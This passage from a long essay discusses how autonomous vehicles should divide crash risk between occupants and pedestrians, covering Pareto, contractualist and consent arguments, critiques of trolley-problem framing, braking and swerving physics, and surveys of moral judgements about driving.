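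On a scale where full sight is worth 1, the considerable impairment is worth 0.8 and the severe one 0.65. The risky medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each boy, compared with 0.8 for the safe one, so both have better prospects with it. But Teresa cares about the worse off. If she knew which boy the risky medicine would leave with the severe impairment, she would choose the safe one for his sake, whether he was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that when you know you would rightly make the same choice whatever the facts turned out to be, you should make that choice now.

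Teresa might say that she did the best she could for each boy with the information she had, just as a guardian would have done. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that an ideal guardian would know what was going to happen to the child, and that if each boy had such a guardian, one of the two would certainly have objected.

Hare considered a similar problem in an earlier book, *The Limits of Kindness*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he contrasted preferring whatever has the best prospects with deferring to the judgement of one's better-informed self. He favoured the first, because improving everyone's prospects is a reason to prefer an option and there seems to be no reason against it. He admitted, however, that the choice between them was "a difficult, open problem".

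The full-information principle is a weaker objection to a utilitarian crash policy than to the risky medicine. The risky medicine leaves one boy worse off than either boy would have been with the safe one. In the crash dilemma, the worst outcome is death under either policy, and more people die if the cars are self-protective. If you would swerve in every such crash knowing who everyone was, the principle supports adopting the utilitarian policy now; if you would always refuse, it supports rejecting it. The prospects are therefore irrelevant under the principle, and the choice still depends on the original question of whether to kill one person or five.

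It would matter more for other crash policies. Suppose a car can either leave both its occupant and a cyclist with a permanent limp, or leave one unhurt and the other with a considerably worse limp, and nobody can tell who would be unhurt. Each might prefer the gamble, as Adam and Bill's uninformed guardians would, but Teresa would choose to leave both with the lesser limp.

### How a description changes a person's prospects

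The philosopher Anna Mahtani raises a different problem, that "better for everyone" may not have a definite meaning. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, she describes a doctor, Penelope, who is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine that both need. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. The receptionist tells Penelope that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones is running late. Penelope doesn't know which of them is Alice.

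Whether giving the full dose to whoever arrived first looks better for everyone than splitting it can depend on which names Penelope uses for the same two people. Under the names Alice and Belinda, each has an expected benefit of 5, compared with 4 if she splits the dose. If she calls them Ms Smith and Ms Jones instead, Ms Smith's expected benefit is 10 and Ms Jones's is 0, which is worse for Ms Jones than splitting the dose.

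The description "the occupant of the next car to crash" works like "Ms Jones". When Ann is identified by name, a utilitarian mandate improves her prospects. But she may also be the person who will be alone in the next car to face the crash dilemma, and that person survives if the car is self-protective and dies if it is utilitarian.

Mahtani allows any list of descriptions, provided the decision-maker knows that it picks out each member of the population exactly once. If another such crash is certain, a list for the town can start with the next occupant, continue with the five pedestrians in order of their distance from the car, and end with everybody else in alphabetical order. On this list, the mandate improves the prospects of 999,999 people and makes the next occupant's much worse.

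One way to complete the definition is to count a policy as better for everyone if it is better for everyone on at least one list. Mahtani argues that this turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. If so, it gives no independent support to minimising deaths. She prefers a stricter reading, on which the policy must be better for everyone on every list. A utilitarian mandate fails that test, but so does a vaccine that saves thousands of children and kills one, since it is worse for "the child who will have the fatal reaction". Failing the strict test is therefore hardly an objection to crash policies in particular.

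A defender of the mandate could insist on identifying people by their ordinary names, because no voter can recognise herself in advance as the next occupant. Mahtani objects that deciding which descriptions matter is itself a moral choice, whereas the principle was supposed to rest only on concern for each person. Kowalczyk, who is less worried by the puzzle, suggests using objective probabilities, which do not depend on what the decision-maker happens to know. Years before a crash, it may be open whether Ann will be in the car, so her chance of dying in it really is small, but a second before the crash it is already settled whether she is in it.

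### Whether each step must be justifiable

Contractualists hold that an action is right if one can justify it to everyone it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, they compare people's complaints in pairs and never add them together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) discusses Johann Frick's proposal for applying this idea to risk, which is to measure a person's complaint by what they could expect to lose before anyone knew the outcome.

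In Frick's example, a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will probably die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child. Frick would choose it, because one can tell each child that it was in their best interest. He would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whose names were known, because one could not honestly tell those children the same thing.

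A utilitarian crash policy resembles the riskier vaccine when a government adopts it, but at the moment of a crash it resembles the vaccine that fails known children. The "decomposition test" in Frick's theory requires each step in a course of action to be justifiable when somebody takes it. If someone must later decide to drive a particular occupant into a wall, that decision must be justifiable to that occupant at the time, even if the policy was justifiable to her when the government adopted it.

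In a car with fixed software, however, adopting the policy may be the last human decision, and whatever follows is its effect. An override button or a remote operator would change that. Kowalczyk describes a lever that you must push from noon until 13:15 to save two people on a track, which kills one person on a footbridge. At 13:00 you see who that person is. Someone who will not kill a known person starts pushing and then stops. The two people on the track still die, and the person on the footbridge has been terrified for nothing. Similarly, if utilitarian cars had an override and occupants had time to use it, most would probably do so, and the mandate would save very few pedestrians.

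A person who foresees this may not start pushing at all. But Kowalczyk changes the case so that you can drop the suitcase at noon or wait until 13:00 to decide, and dropping it early traumatises the two survivors. Someone who would refuse at 13:00 now has a reason to act at noon, before finding out who is inside, even though pushing it at 13:00 would be better for the survivors. Kowalczyk calls avoiding information in this way irrational and immoral. Locking a car's software in advance is easier to defend, because it need not make anyone worse off.

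Thomson once held a view that would support carrying out the policy. According to Kowalczyk, her 1990 book *The Realm of Rights* allowed killing a member of a group if it had been to every member's advantage that one of them would later die, and the only thing that had changed was that they now knew who. The occupant of a utilitarian car seems to fit this exception, since she belonged to the group whose risk the policy reduced. Kowalczyk objects that whether killing someone today is permissible would then depend on what people knew decades ago, with no clear limit on how far back to look. This objection is weaker for a law that has a known starting date and that pedestrians have relied on ever since. Thomson seems to have changed her mind by 2008.

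Rüger thinks Frick makes an earlier mistake in letting ignorance weaken a complaint at all. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose between one shot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, and 25 shots at the others, which will permanently disfigure the people inside and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should spare her.

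If the boxes are opaque, the single fatal shot gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.62, compared with 9.52 for the 25 other shots. Frick's theory therefore favours killing whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should matter, and argues that the theory ends up letting the sum of small harms outweigh a death.

A vehicle standard to "minimise harm", which Gogoll and Müller propose, could sacrifice one person to spare many others from scars if it adds up injuries. This objection helps less in choosing between one death and five. If contractualists judge by outcomes and compare complaints one at a time, the occupant's complaint is as strong as any pedestrian's, and they need another reason to break the tie.

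### What the rider has agreed to

A rider can have good reason to accept a policy without having accepted it. If she knew about the policy, had a reasonable alternative and agreed, she has only a weak complaint at the moment of the crash. She has also been safer on foot because other people's cars would have sacrificed their occupants for her. She is a little like someone who agrees to draw straws for a dangerous job and then draws the short one.

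However, people can usually take back their consent to bodily harm. A patient who has signed a form can change her mind on the way to the operating theatre, and so can someone who has promised a kidney to a stranger. The rider has the same reason to want to withdraw, but by then five other people are in the road, and they may have been relying on the same policy. Grabbing the wheel would be understandable, but it does not follow that she is wronged when the car follows the policy she accepted.

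Whether an occupant's acceptance counts as consent depends largely on whether she had a real choice. Someone who lives miles from a bus stop and can't drive may tap "accept" because she has no other way to get to work. A vote would not provide that consent either, since Bracanović points out that a majority can be wrong about what it is right to do to people.

Bracanović draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never use a person merely as a means. Using someone as a means is acceptable if they agree, or if we can reasonably presume that they would. A customer uses a delivery driver to get a pizza, and the driver uses the customer to earn his wages. But nobody can presume that the driver would agree to be run over so that the customer's car doesn't hit the back of a truck. Bracanović uses this example to argue against self-protective settings. It shows that lack of consent is an objection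 to those settings as well as to sacrificing an occupant, because the five pedestrians whom a self-protective car kills have not agreed to die for its occupant.

A child in the car has not accepted the policy, though a parent may have accepted it on the child's behalf. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's guardians consider only the child's own interest. A guardian who knew only the general risks would accept a policy that made the child safer overall, but would refuse it if they knew that this child would be in this crash. Parents don't have that knowledge when they let a child travel by car, so accepting the policy can be a responsible decision. But the child has not waived anything, and so has a stronger complaint than a parent in the next seat who made the choice.

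A taxi passenger has chosen a ride but may never have heard of the company's crash policy. A notice in the app would help, but it would mean little to someone trying to get home at midnight with no other cab available. Fairness is a better argument than consent for sacrificing her, because she benefits from the policy whenever she walks near other utilitarian cars.

This appeal to fairness is weaker for a bystander, such as a man standing in his front garden when a car swerves towards him to avoid five people in the road. The policy may have made him safer as a pedestrian, but nobody asked whether he wanted that benefit in exchange for the risk of being hit. Just as a driver doesn't owe money to a stranger who washes his windscreen unasked, the man may not owe anything for a benefit he never agreed to.

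### People outside the danger

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, base their objection to harm minimisation on the difference between people "involved" and "uninvolved" in an impending crash. They also think that Gogoll and Müller's contractarian method, used to find a rule that self-interested people would all accept, cannot account for it.

They compare the method with Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, in which the chooser has an equal chance, 1/N, of occupying each of N positions. If Uᵢ is the well-being of the person in position i, the chooser's expected well-being is

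EU = Σ (1/N) · Uᵢ = (1/N) Σ Uᵢ

which is also the average well-being, so self-interest favours the highest average. Harsanyi was concerned with distributing resources, whereas Gogoll and Müller's argument distributes death and injury.

Hübner and White think this brings it closer to the "survival lottery" that John Harris described in 1975. In Harris's imaginary society, when two or more patients need different organs and none are available, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Everyone's prospects improve, because each member is more likely to receive an organ than to be killed for one, but almost everybody still finds the scheme appalling.

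Anyone who says that better prospects justify a crash policy has to explain why they don't also justify the organ lottery. One answer is that the lottery doesn't improve people's prospects. Thomson thought that being seized off the street for one's organs was a worse way to die than organ failure after a long illness. Utilitarians also worry about how such a practice would affect everybody else, and Bracanović mentions that people might become afraid to visit hospitals, which could lead to more deaths than the organs would prevent. These answers make the objection depend on how people would react, so it would disappear if people got used to the lottery.

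Hübner and White use two of Foot's medical examples to look for a difference in people's rights. A doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a little instead of one who needs it all, but may not kill one patient to share out his organs among five others. In the first example, everyone has only a positive right, a claim to be helped. In the second, the patient who would be killed has a negative right not to be interfered with, which is stronger. Hübner and White would keep harm minimisation but add constraints that protect people who are not involved in the crash.

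The man in the garden is the clearest example of someone uninvolved. The occupant is harder to classify. She is in no danger if the car stays on course, so swerving looks like interfering with someone who was safe. But she is riding in the car that is about to kill five people, and it is on the road because she wanted to go somewhere.

Foot's tram case is a further problem for the part of the objection that relies on negative and positive rights. The one man is in no danger until the driver steers towards him, but Foot still favoured steering, because the five have a negative right too. If whoever controls an AV is in the driver's position, the five pedestrians have more than a claim to be rescued, and the number of people on each side matters again. Hübner and White also offer a version based on Thomson's work, in which some people have stronger claims against interference than others. That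 version needs a reason why someone in a garden has a stronger claim than someone on a track.

### Cars with no ethics settings

Bracanović would give AVs no ethics settings, meaning no programmed rules for choosing one human life over another. He accepts that such rules might save more lives, but thinks AVs without them would reduce traffic deaths sufficiently and avoid the moral damage that the other policies cause.

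He thinks speed and automation are not the main source of that damage. He imagines stopping time mid-crash so that a committee of experts could decide at leisure whom to sacrifice. He argues that the committee would still be using the people concerned merely as means unless it consulted them, and that a government that programmed the decision in advance would be doing the same.

He also makes a utilitarian argument about fear, borrowed from Peter Singer. If scientists abducted people from parks for lethal experiments, everyone who went to a park would be afraid, and that fear would count against the experiments in addition to the victims' suffering. Riders might feel a similar fear of a car that could sacrifice them. But pedestrians might be just as afraid of cars that would never swerve to save them, and in the town with equal exposure, never swerving would lead to five times as many deaths.

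Suppose that a car without ethics settings brakes in its lane when it can't stop in time. If its brakes fail as it heads for a wall with pedestrians to one side, for example, it hits the wall, whereas a self-protective car would swerve into the pedestrians to save its occupant. In the town's ten annual dilemmas, however, the pedestrians are always straight ahead, so cars without settings would kill 50 people a year there, 40 more than utilitarian cars would.

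Bracanović can reply that failing to prevent those deaths is less bad than selecting people to be killed. His position depends on this serious moral claim. The general safety gains from automation don't support it, because the other crash policies would bring the same gains if people were equally willing to ride under them.

### Leaving the decision to chance

The policies discussed so far settle in advance which side will live. A car could instead choose at random when the crash occurs, so that each side has some chance. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, reviews the arguments for sacrificing the user, protecting the user and randomising between the two. Randomising is attractive in practice because it would give reluctant buyers some protection while still saving the larger group part of the time.

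If a car sacrifices its lone occupant with probability s and otherwise kills five pedestrians, the expected number of deaths is

s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Always sacrificing the occupant causes one death. A lottery that saves the other five people with probability s adds 4(1 − s) expected deaths. With a fair coin, s is 1/2. A weighted lottery could draw one of the six people at random and save everyone on that person's side, which makes s 5/6.

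| Rule for one occupant against five pedestrians | Occupant's chance of dying | Each pedestrian's chance of dying | Expected deaths | Deaths added by not always saving the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sacrifice the occupant | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted lottery | 83% | 17% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Always protect the occupant | 0% | 100% | 5 | 4 |

With ten such dilemmas a year, the town would have about 17 deaths under the weighted lottery, 30 under the fair coin, and 10 if the cars always saved the five.

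The case for accepting the higher risk of a coin toss is that people with equally strong claims should have an equal chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their full-information principle leaves room for such concerns. Frick's way of measuring complaints also seems to favour the coin toss at the moment of the crash. Always sacrificing the occupant, or always sparing them, leaves somebody certain to die, whereas a coin toss reduces the highest individual risk to 50%, the lowest any rule can achieve. When the government adopts the policy, however, the same method favours always sacrificing the occupant, because everyone's annual risk is then 1 in 100,000, compared with 3 in 100,000 under the coin toss. Requiring the decision to be justifiable to each person at the moment of the crash could therefore triple the risk for all of them.

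Rüger's vaccine example counts against tossing a coin. Doctors choose at random between two equally good vaccines, each certain to fail a different group of 1,000 unknown children. If they then learn which children the chosen vaccine will fail, he sees no reason to switch, because that would be an "unnecessary second lottery". In a town where everyone is equally likely to be in either position, chance has already decided who is in the car and who is in the road. Tossing a coin in the car would be a second lottery, and it would kill two more people on average.

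In reality, whether someone is riding or walking is not purely a matter of luck, so a second draw by coin toss may be fairer than this suggests. A utilitarian mandate would raise the frequent rider's risk from 2 to 3 per 100,000, while the coin toss would raise it only to 2.5. But the coin toss would shift risk onto people who walk more and endanger others less.

Bodenschatz finds moral arguments for each of the three options in abstract thought experiments, then considers what might favour one over the others for AVs. Randomising would only partly remedy free-riding. A car that tosses a coin would halve the extra risk that a utilitarian car imposes on its owner, but buyers could still avoid the rest by choosing a self-protective car. However, buyers may care about more than the size of the risk, as did the passengers who chose the compromise manoeuvre in the study by Bruno and colleagues.

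## The case against modelling vehicle ethics on trolley problems

The arguments about prospects and consent all assume a car that must kill either its occupant or someone else. Many philosophers and engineers consider this a poor model of the ethics of driving. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, called the trolley problem a "red herring" for anyone thinking about AVs.

Some critics doubt that a trolley-style crash could happen at all, while others say that no software could recognise one or that the example leaves out what matters morally. Even if an objection is a good reason not to design software around the dilemma, it may not undermine the survey results about people's attitudes.

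### Whether a car could face the dilemma

A car that notices people in time to choose whom to hit could usually have noticed them in time to brake. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich develops this objection carefully. A trolley case requires an unavoidable collision and a car that can still control who gets hurt, and he doubts that these conditions often coincide. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't steer by choice either, because failures tend to occur together. If the car is working and moving slowly, it can choose, but hitting a wall would injure its passenger without killing them. If it is moving fast enough for the crash to be fatal, it may have no time to do anything.

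Some simple physics helps to test this. A car travelling at speed v with a braking deceleration of a stops in a distance of

d = v² / 2a

so doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. Moving sideways takes roughly the same time at any speed, so doubling the speed only doubles the distance the car covers while swerving. Suppose that a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, accelerates sideways at 5, and must move 1.5 metres to miss a pedestrian. It has a choice only if the pedestrian appears too close for it to stop but far enough away for it to swerve.

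| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve | Range in which the car can swerve but not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 6.5 m | none |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 10.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 17.2 m | 13.7 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 21.5 m | 26.7 m |

A delay in reacting adds the same distance to braking and swerving, so it doesn't change the size of the range in which a car could swerve around a pedestrian but not stop in time. At 50 km/h, that range is little more than a metre deep, and a car that braked would hit a pedestrian within it at about 16 km/h or less. At 100 km/h, a car that braked for someone 25 metres ahead would still hit them at about 70 km/h. Himmelreich's objection is therefore strong for city streets and weaker for fast roads, where fewer people walk.

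Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, reply to the claim that trolley-like crashes are too rare to matter. Cars travel billions of miles a year, so even very unlikely events will happen, especially while AVs share the road with human drivers. Himmelreich agrees that rarity alone is a poor argument.

The car must do something when the rare case arises, as defenders add, but a general instruction to brake hard in lane would cover it without anyone having decided whom to kill. Anyone who wants a special rule has to show that it would work better than braking, and whether it would depends on how reliably the car recognises the situation.

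### Uncertain detections and injuries

The Moral Machine assumes that its cars recognise everyone and foresee every death with complete certainty. Its creators called these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable, in a passage quoted in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023). A real car may be unsure whether a collision is coming and what each manoeuvre would do.

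Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, adds that current systems can't always tell how many people are ahead, let alone their age or social status. Hölzer is a doctoral researcher in Hamburg who works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving. His article reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars.

Detection errors matter most when the event is rare, because false alarms may then outnumber real cases. Suppose a fleet's software reports 11 crash dilemmas in a year. One is real, and the other ten are shadows, plastic bags or people who would have stepped back in time. If the cars follow a rule of sacrificing one occupant to save five pedestrians, they swerve into a barrier every time and 11 occupants die. If they always stay in lane, five pedestrians die, so the rule causes six more deaths.

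A car that minimised *expected* deaths would avoid this mistake. Let r be the probability that five people are really there and would die. Staying in lane then causes 5r expected deaths and swerving causes 1, so the car should swerve only if r is greater than 1/5. Here r is 1/11, so it should brake. Uncertainty changes which action minimises expected deaths, but does not refute the policy of minimising them.

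Rules against killing are hard to apply to ordinary risk. Every car journey carries some chance of killing someone, and an engineer cannot work out from a rule never to kill an innocent person how small that chance must be. The legal scholar Barbara Fried concluded that none of the principles from four decades of trolley problems could deal with this kind of risk.

Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default response in a crash. A car that swerves may enter another lane or leave the road, where it may lose grip, roll over or hit someone its sensors had missed. He cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which allows evasive action only if it is at least as safe as braking. Braking is more predictable than swerving, but it may do more harm when a car on a fast road has a clear shoulder beside it. Hölzer allows for this by recommending braking only until engineers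 can manage the uncertainties of swerving.

### Software without a rule about whom to kill

Roff's main objection is about how AVs make decisions. She expects them to use something like a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. The car's sensors can't capture the full state of the road, because their range is limited and a parked van may hide a child. The car therefore keeps a "belief", which assigns a probability to each possible state. For each belief, a policy specifies an action, such as slowing slightly or changing lane. After every action, the car measures again, updates its belief and takes the next action.

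The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

E[ Σ γᵗ · rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The engineers decide what earns a reward. The car makes many small choices in sequence and never faces a single decision with two known outcomes.

Roff adds that engineers can't simply insert a trolley rule into software that learns. They would have to stage the dilemma hundreds or thousands of times and mark one outcome as correct. She mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Engineers could not learn from more crashes which outcome to mark as correct in a moral dilemma.

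Himmelreich thinks that trolley cases suit software with explicit principles better than they suit neural networks, whose choices are often hard to explain. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that people make the most important moral decision in advance, when they plan how to program the cars.

These objections hold against the idea that a car contains an instruction such as "if five people are ahead, kill the occupant". But the weights in a reward function can settle the same conflict without such an instruction, as they do in Goodall's severity score. If every collision carries a penalty of 100 points, hitting one person scores the same as hitting ten. Roff wants engineers to be open about such trade-offs but says trolley problems have no place in them. This goes too far, because choosing the weights means deciding how much each person's death counts.

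### Fault, duty and the source of the danger

Trolley cases usually leave out how people came to be in danger. Nyholm and Smids object that this sets aside moral and legal responsibility, which matter a great deal after a real crash. Hölzer expects that most dilemmas on real roads would begin with someone breaking the law. He questions weighing the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger.

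Many of the people who build AVs share this concern. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, of whom 33 had helped develop AVs, ten worked in automation or traffic control more generally, and three were regulators. The interviews used two scenarios. In one, an AV comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the AV, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then varied the details to see what would change each expert's mind.

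| Reason | Experts who gave it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 17 | a car should spare a school bus of children rather than one person |
| Traffic rules | 10 | a car should not mount the pavement |
| Responsibility and risk | 10 | someone on the wrong side of the road bears responsibility |
| Character | 5 | a car should spare a good person rather than a murderer |
| Protecting the occupant | 3 | the people in the vehicle have to survive |

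Some experts gave more than one reason. Eight would not sacrifice the pedestrian in the boulder case however the interviewers changed it, because the occupant, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risk of travelling. This reasoning is close to Berkey's view that riders should bear more of the danger. However, sparing the pedestrian in this scenario also means staying on the road and not swerving, so an expert could favour it without thinking that riders owe pedestrians anything.

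Even some people who wanted to save the larger number had practical reasons. They said a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so steering away from the group is safer.

The interviews can't show which reason matters most, because the interviewers adapted their questions to each person's answers. They also don't show what the experts' companies program. Thirteen experts kept their original opinions in both scenarios, eight changed their minds in both, and 11 wavered. Milford and colleagues describe another six, who would not really answer, as evasive, but some of them were making the critics' points. One said that steering and braking are continuous, and another wanted the car to distribute risk according to several principles.

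Researchers can easily add fault to a trolley case, as Frank and colleagues did with a pedestrian crossing against a red light. This objection therefore counts against basing a crash policy on a case without such details, but not against using trolley cases to find out what people care about.

Paulo and Kirchmair defend trolley cases as thought experiments that isolate one moral question, and borrow the phrase "laboratory of the mind" to describe such experiments. Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, says the cases test whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. In 2020, Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases against the objections that they won't happen and that they differ morally from real crashes.

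An unrealistic case can reveal something real, just as an optician can test one eye by covering the other, though people normally see with both. The difficulty lies in using the result to write a law. Hölzer complains that Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when defending trolley cases, then tell lawmakers that probabilities matter.

### Surveys that let people decline to choose

Most trolley surveys make people choose which group to save, which may exaggerate how strongly they feel. Hölzer discusses an experiment by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that added the option of treating both groups equally. The share of participants who would save people of higher social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

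The results on whether to save more lives are disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants still wanted to save more lives and 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer checked the experiment's supplementary data and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the two figures, though he presents this as a possible misreading that needs clarification.

If Hölzer is right, public approval of minimising deaths may be much weaker than forced choices suggest. Study 1 in the 2016 surveys found strong approval of the sacrifice, but it offered only two options. Study 4 found a gap between what people want for other people's cars and what they want for their own. This problem affects Study 4 less, because participants could divide their points evenly. An equal-treatment option might change the level of approval without closing that gap.

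Tolmeijer and colleagues changed several features at once. Their participants saw more realistic pictures from the viewpoint of a driver, a pedestrian or an observer, and could answer "no preference". Some had only 15 seconds to decide. The researchers found that such changes led to different outcomes, and questioned how far earlier results apply to real traffic. They also cite a survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produced the best result.

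### Crosswalks, left turns and statistical deaths

Critics also say that trolley cases distract from ordinary driving. Himmelreich's main example is a car approaching a crosswalk with a poor view of the pavement. A human driver slows down a bit, but an engineer has to decide exactly how much, and every car with the same software will then slow by that amount at every such crosswalk.

Human drivers' willingness to stop varies with the pedestrian's age, race and income, so a car that copied them would treat pedestrians unequally. If a car always stops, pedestrians may learn to step out in front of it. American courts base damages partly on the income that a victim's dependants have lost, so a manufacturer could save money by making its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Roff would widen the discussion to questions such as whether delivery by AV would help people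 who live far from a supermarket or only those who can already afford it.

It is hard to know how much attention trolley cases divert from safety work. Philosophers who stopped discussing them would not thereby improve braking software, but the debate may have distorted what the public worries about. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite research in which potential buyers considered ethical dilemmas the most important issue for AVs to address.

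Ordinary driving can also involve a conflict between occupants and pedestrians. Suppose a fleet approaches crosswalks a billion times a year, and its engineers can choose between two driving styles. The cautious style gives pedestrians more time, but its harder braking causes more rear-end crashes.

| Driving style | Pedestrian deaths | Occupant deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 30 | 2 | 32 |
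| Cautious | 10 | 5 | 15 |

This is a statistical version of the trolley problem. Nobody chooses a victim, and the cautious style adds only 3 in a billion to the occupants' risk at each crosswalk. Over a year, however, 20 fewer pedestrians and three more occupants die. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine have said that the problems in real life are statistical ones of this kind, and that people should solve those instead. In 2019, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan drew a comparison with bull bars, metal frames that protect the front of a vehicle but make it more dangerous to anyone it hits.

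The statistical version avoids several of the objections because it does not need a rare emergency, certain deaths or a rule about whom to kill. It also changes the temptation buyers face. A rider who chooses the brisk style gains a tiny amount of safety but may save time on every trip, and is more likely to notice the time saved. Himmelreich asks whether someone who is late for a meeting should be allowed to pay for a faster setting. The 2016 surveys covered dying in a crash, so they don't show how people would answer his question.

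### Studying judgements of ordinary driving

Researchers at North Carolina State University have tried to study everyday driving directly. Under their Agent-Deed-Consequence model, people judge an action by the agent's character and intentions, whether the action follows the rules, and its outcome. Trolley cases usually leave out the agent's character.

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a parent who is late driving a child to school comes to a yellow light. The story has eight versions, which vary whether the parent is caring or abusive, whether the parent stops or speeds up, and whether the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. Each participant read one version of this story and one version of a similar story about taking a cat to the vet,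 and rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

Following the rules raised the average rating by 2.7 points, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. In the school story, a caring parent who sped up scored 4.6, about the same as an abusive parent who stopped (4.7). The cat story explained very little of the variation in ratings, so the findings depend mostly on the school story.

The factors also interacted. A good outcome added 2.1 points for a good driver but only 0.8 for a bad one. This counts against the "laboratory" defence of trolley cases, because the weight people give to an outcome in isolation may change once they know more about the situation.

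Philosophers who favoured different moral theories gave similar ratings. In the NC State press release *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, the philosopher Veljko Dubljević said the findings could therefore be generalised and that the technique had "tremendous potential for AI training". That was optimistic, because the 159 participants whom the questionnaire classed as virtue ethicists also agreed strongly, on average, with statements about rules and consequences. Only 37 participants were classed as deontologists, which made differences between the groups hard to detect.

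A larger study then produced a different result. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave 457 professional ethicists slightly adapted versions of the two stories. About half read them, and the others watched them as short computer-generated videos.

| Difference in average rating | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character compared with bad | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Following the rule compared with breaking it | −1.4 | +1.7 |
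| No collision compared with a collision | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rules more highly than those who followed them. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have thought the violations were minor or justified. An engineer who trained a car on these ratings would reward it for breaking traffic rules. The ethicists' preferred moral theories again made no detectable difference, this time with groups of similar size. The researchers also showed driving scenes on a 360-degree screen to 146 students. Across both studies, character had a strong and consistent effect, while the effects of rules and outcomes were less robust.

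It is unclear how to apply the most reliable finding to an AV, because an AV can't be a caring or abusive parent, though Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may read something like character into a car's driving style. Participants also knew whether a collision had happened, but software has to act on risks before it knows the outcome. The method may help engineers learn which everyday manoeuvres people find objectionable, but these studies did not cover how to divide risk between occupants and pedestrians or which car people would buy.

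### Effects on the surveys, the software and the Pareto argument

The objections differ in what they undermine.

| Objection | What people said in surveys | Using the dilemma to design software | The Pareto argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crash is very rare | unaffected | a general rule such as braking may be enough | the gains are smaller |
| Outcomes are uncertain | approval may change | false alarms can make swerving deadlier | survives if the policy minimises expected deaths |
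| Software has no rule about whom to kill | unaffected | the choice lies in the weights | unaffected |
| The cases leave out fault | approval may change | the car may need to consider traffic rules | the arithmetic survives, but some people may have weaker claims to protection |
| Ordinary driving matters more | unaffected | engineers should work on that first | applies to everyday risks as well |

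The surveys measure attitudes, which people can hold about crashes that never happen. Buyers who believe a car might sacrifice them may refuse it even if engineers know that the situation will hardly ever arise. Himmelreich himself considers revealing this social dilemma a legitimate use of trolley cases. The surveys' use of forced choices and certain deaths raises more serious doubts, because it may have affected how many people approved of the sacrifice.

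The rarer crash dilemmas are, the smaller the benefit of a utilitarian policy, though the same people benefit. If dilemmas were a thousand times rarer in the town where everyone rides and walks equally, the policy would cut each person's yearly risk from 5 in 100 million to 1 in 100 million. That is still an ex ante Pareto improvement, but a few false alarms could cancel it out.

The argument may be more useful for everyday driving, where the benefits could be larger. In the crosswalk example, the cautious style prevents 20 pedestrian deaths for every three occupant deaths it adds, so someone with average exposure to both risks gains from it. A person would lose only if their exposure as an occupant were more than 6.7 times their exposure as a pedestrian, with each measured relative to the average. Some people who are driven everywhere would still lose.

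## How working vehicles distribute risk between occupants and others

In a working vehicle, the driving style usually comes from a motion planner, the part of the software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. An engineer doesn't usually choose the style directly, as the crosswalk example implied. The planner makes a new decision every few moments throughout the journey, almost always without an emergency, and each decision affects how much danger the occupant and everyone nearby face.

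### Choosing a path

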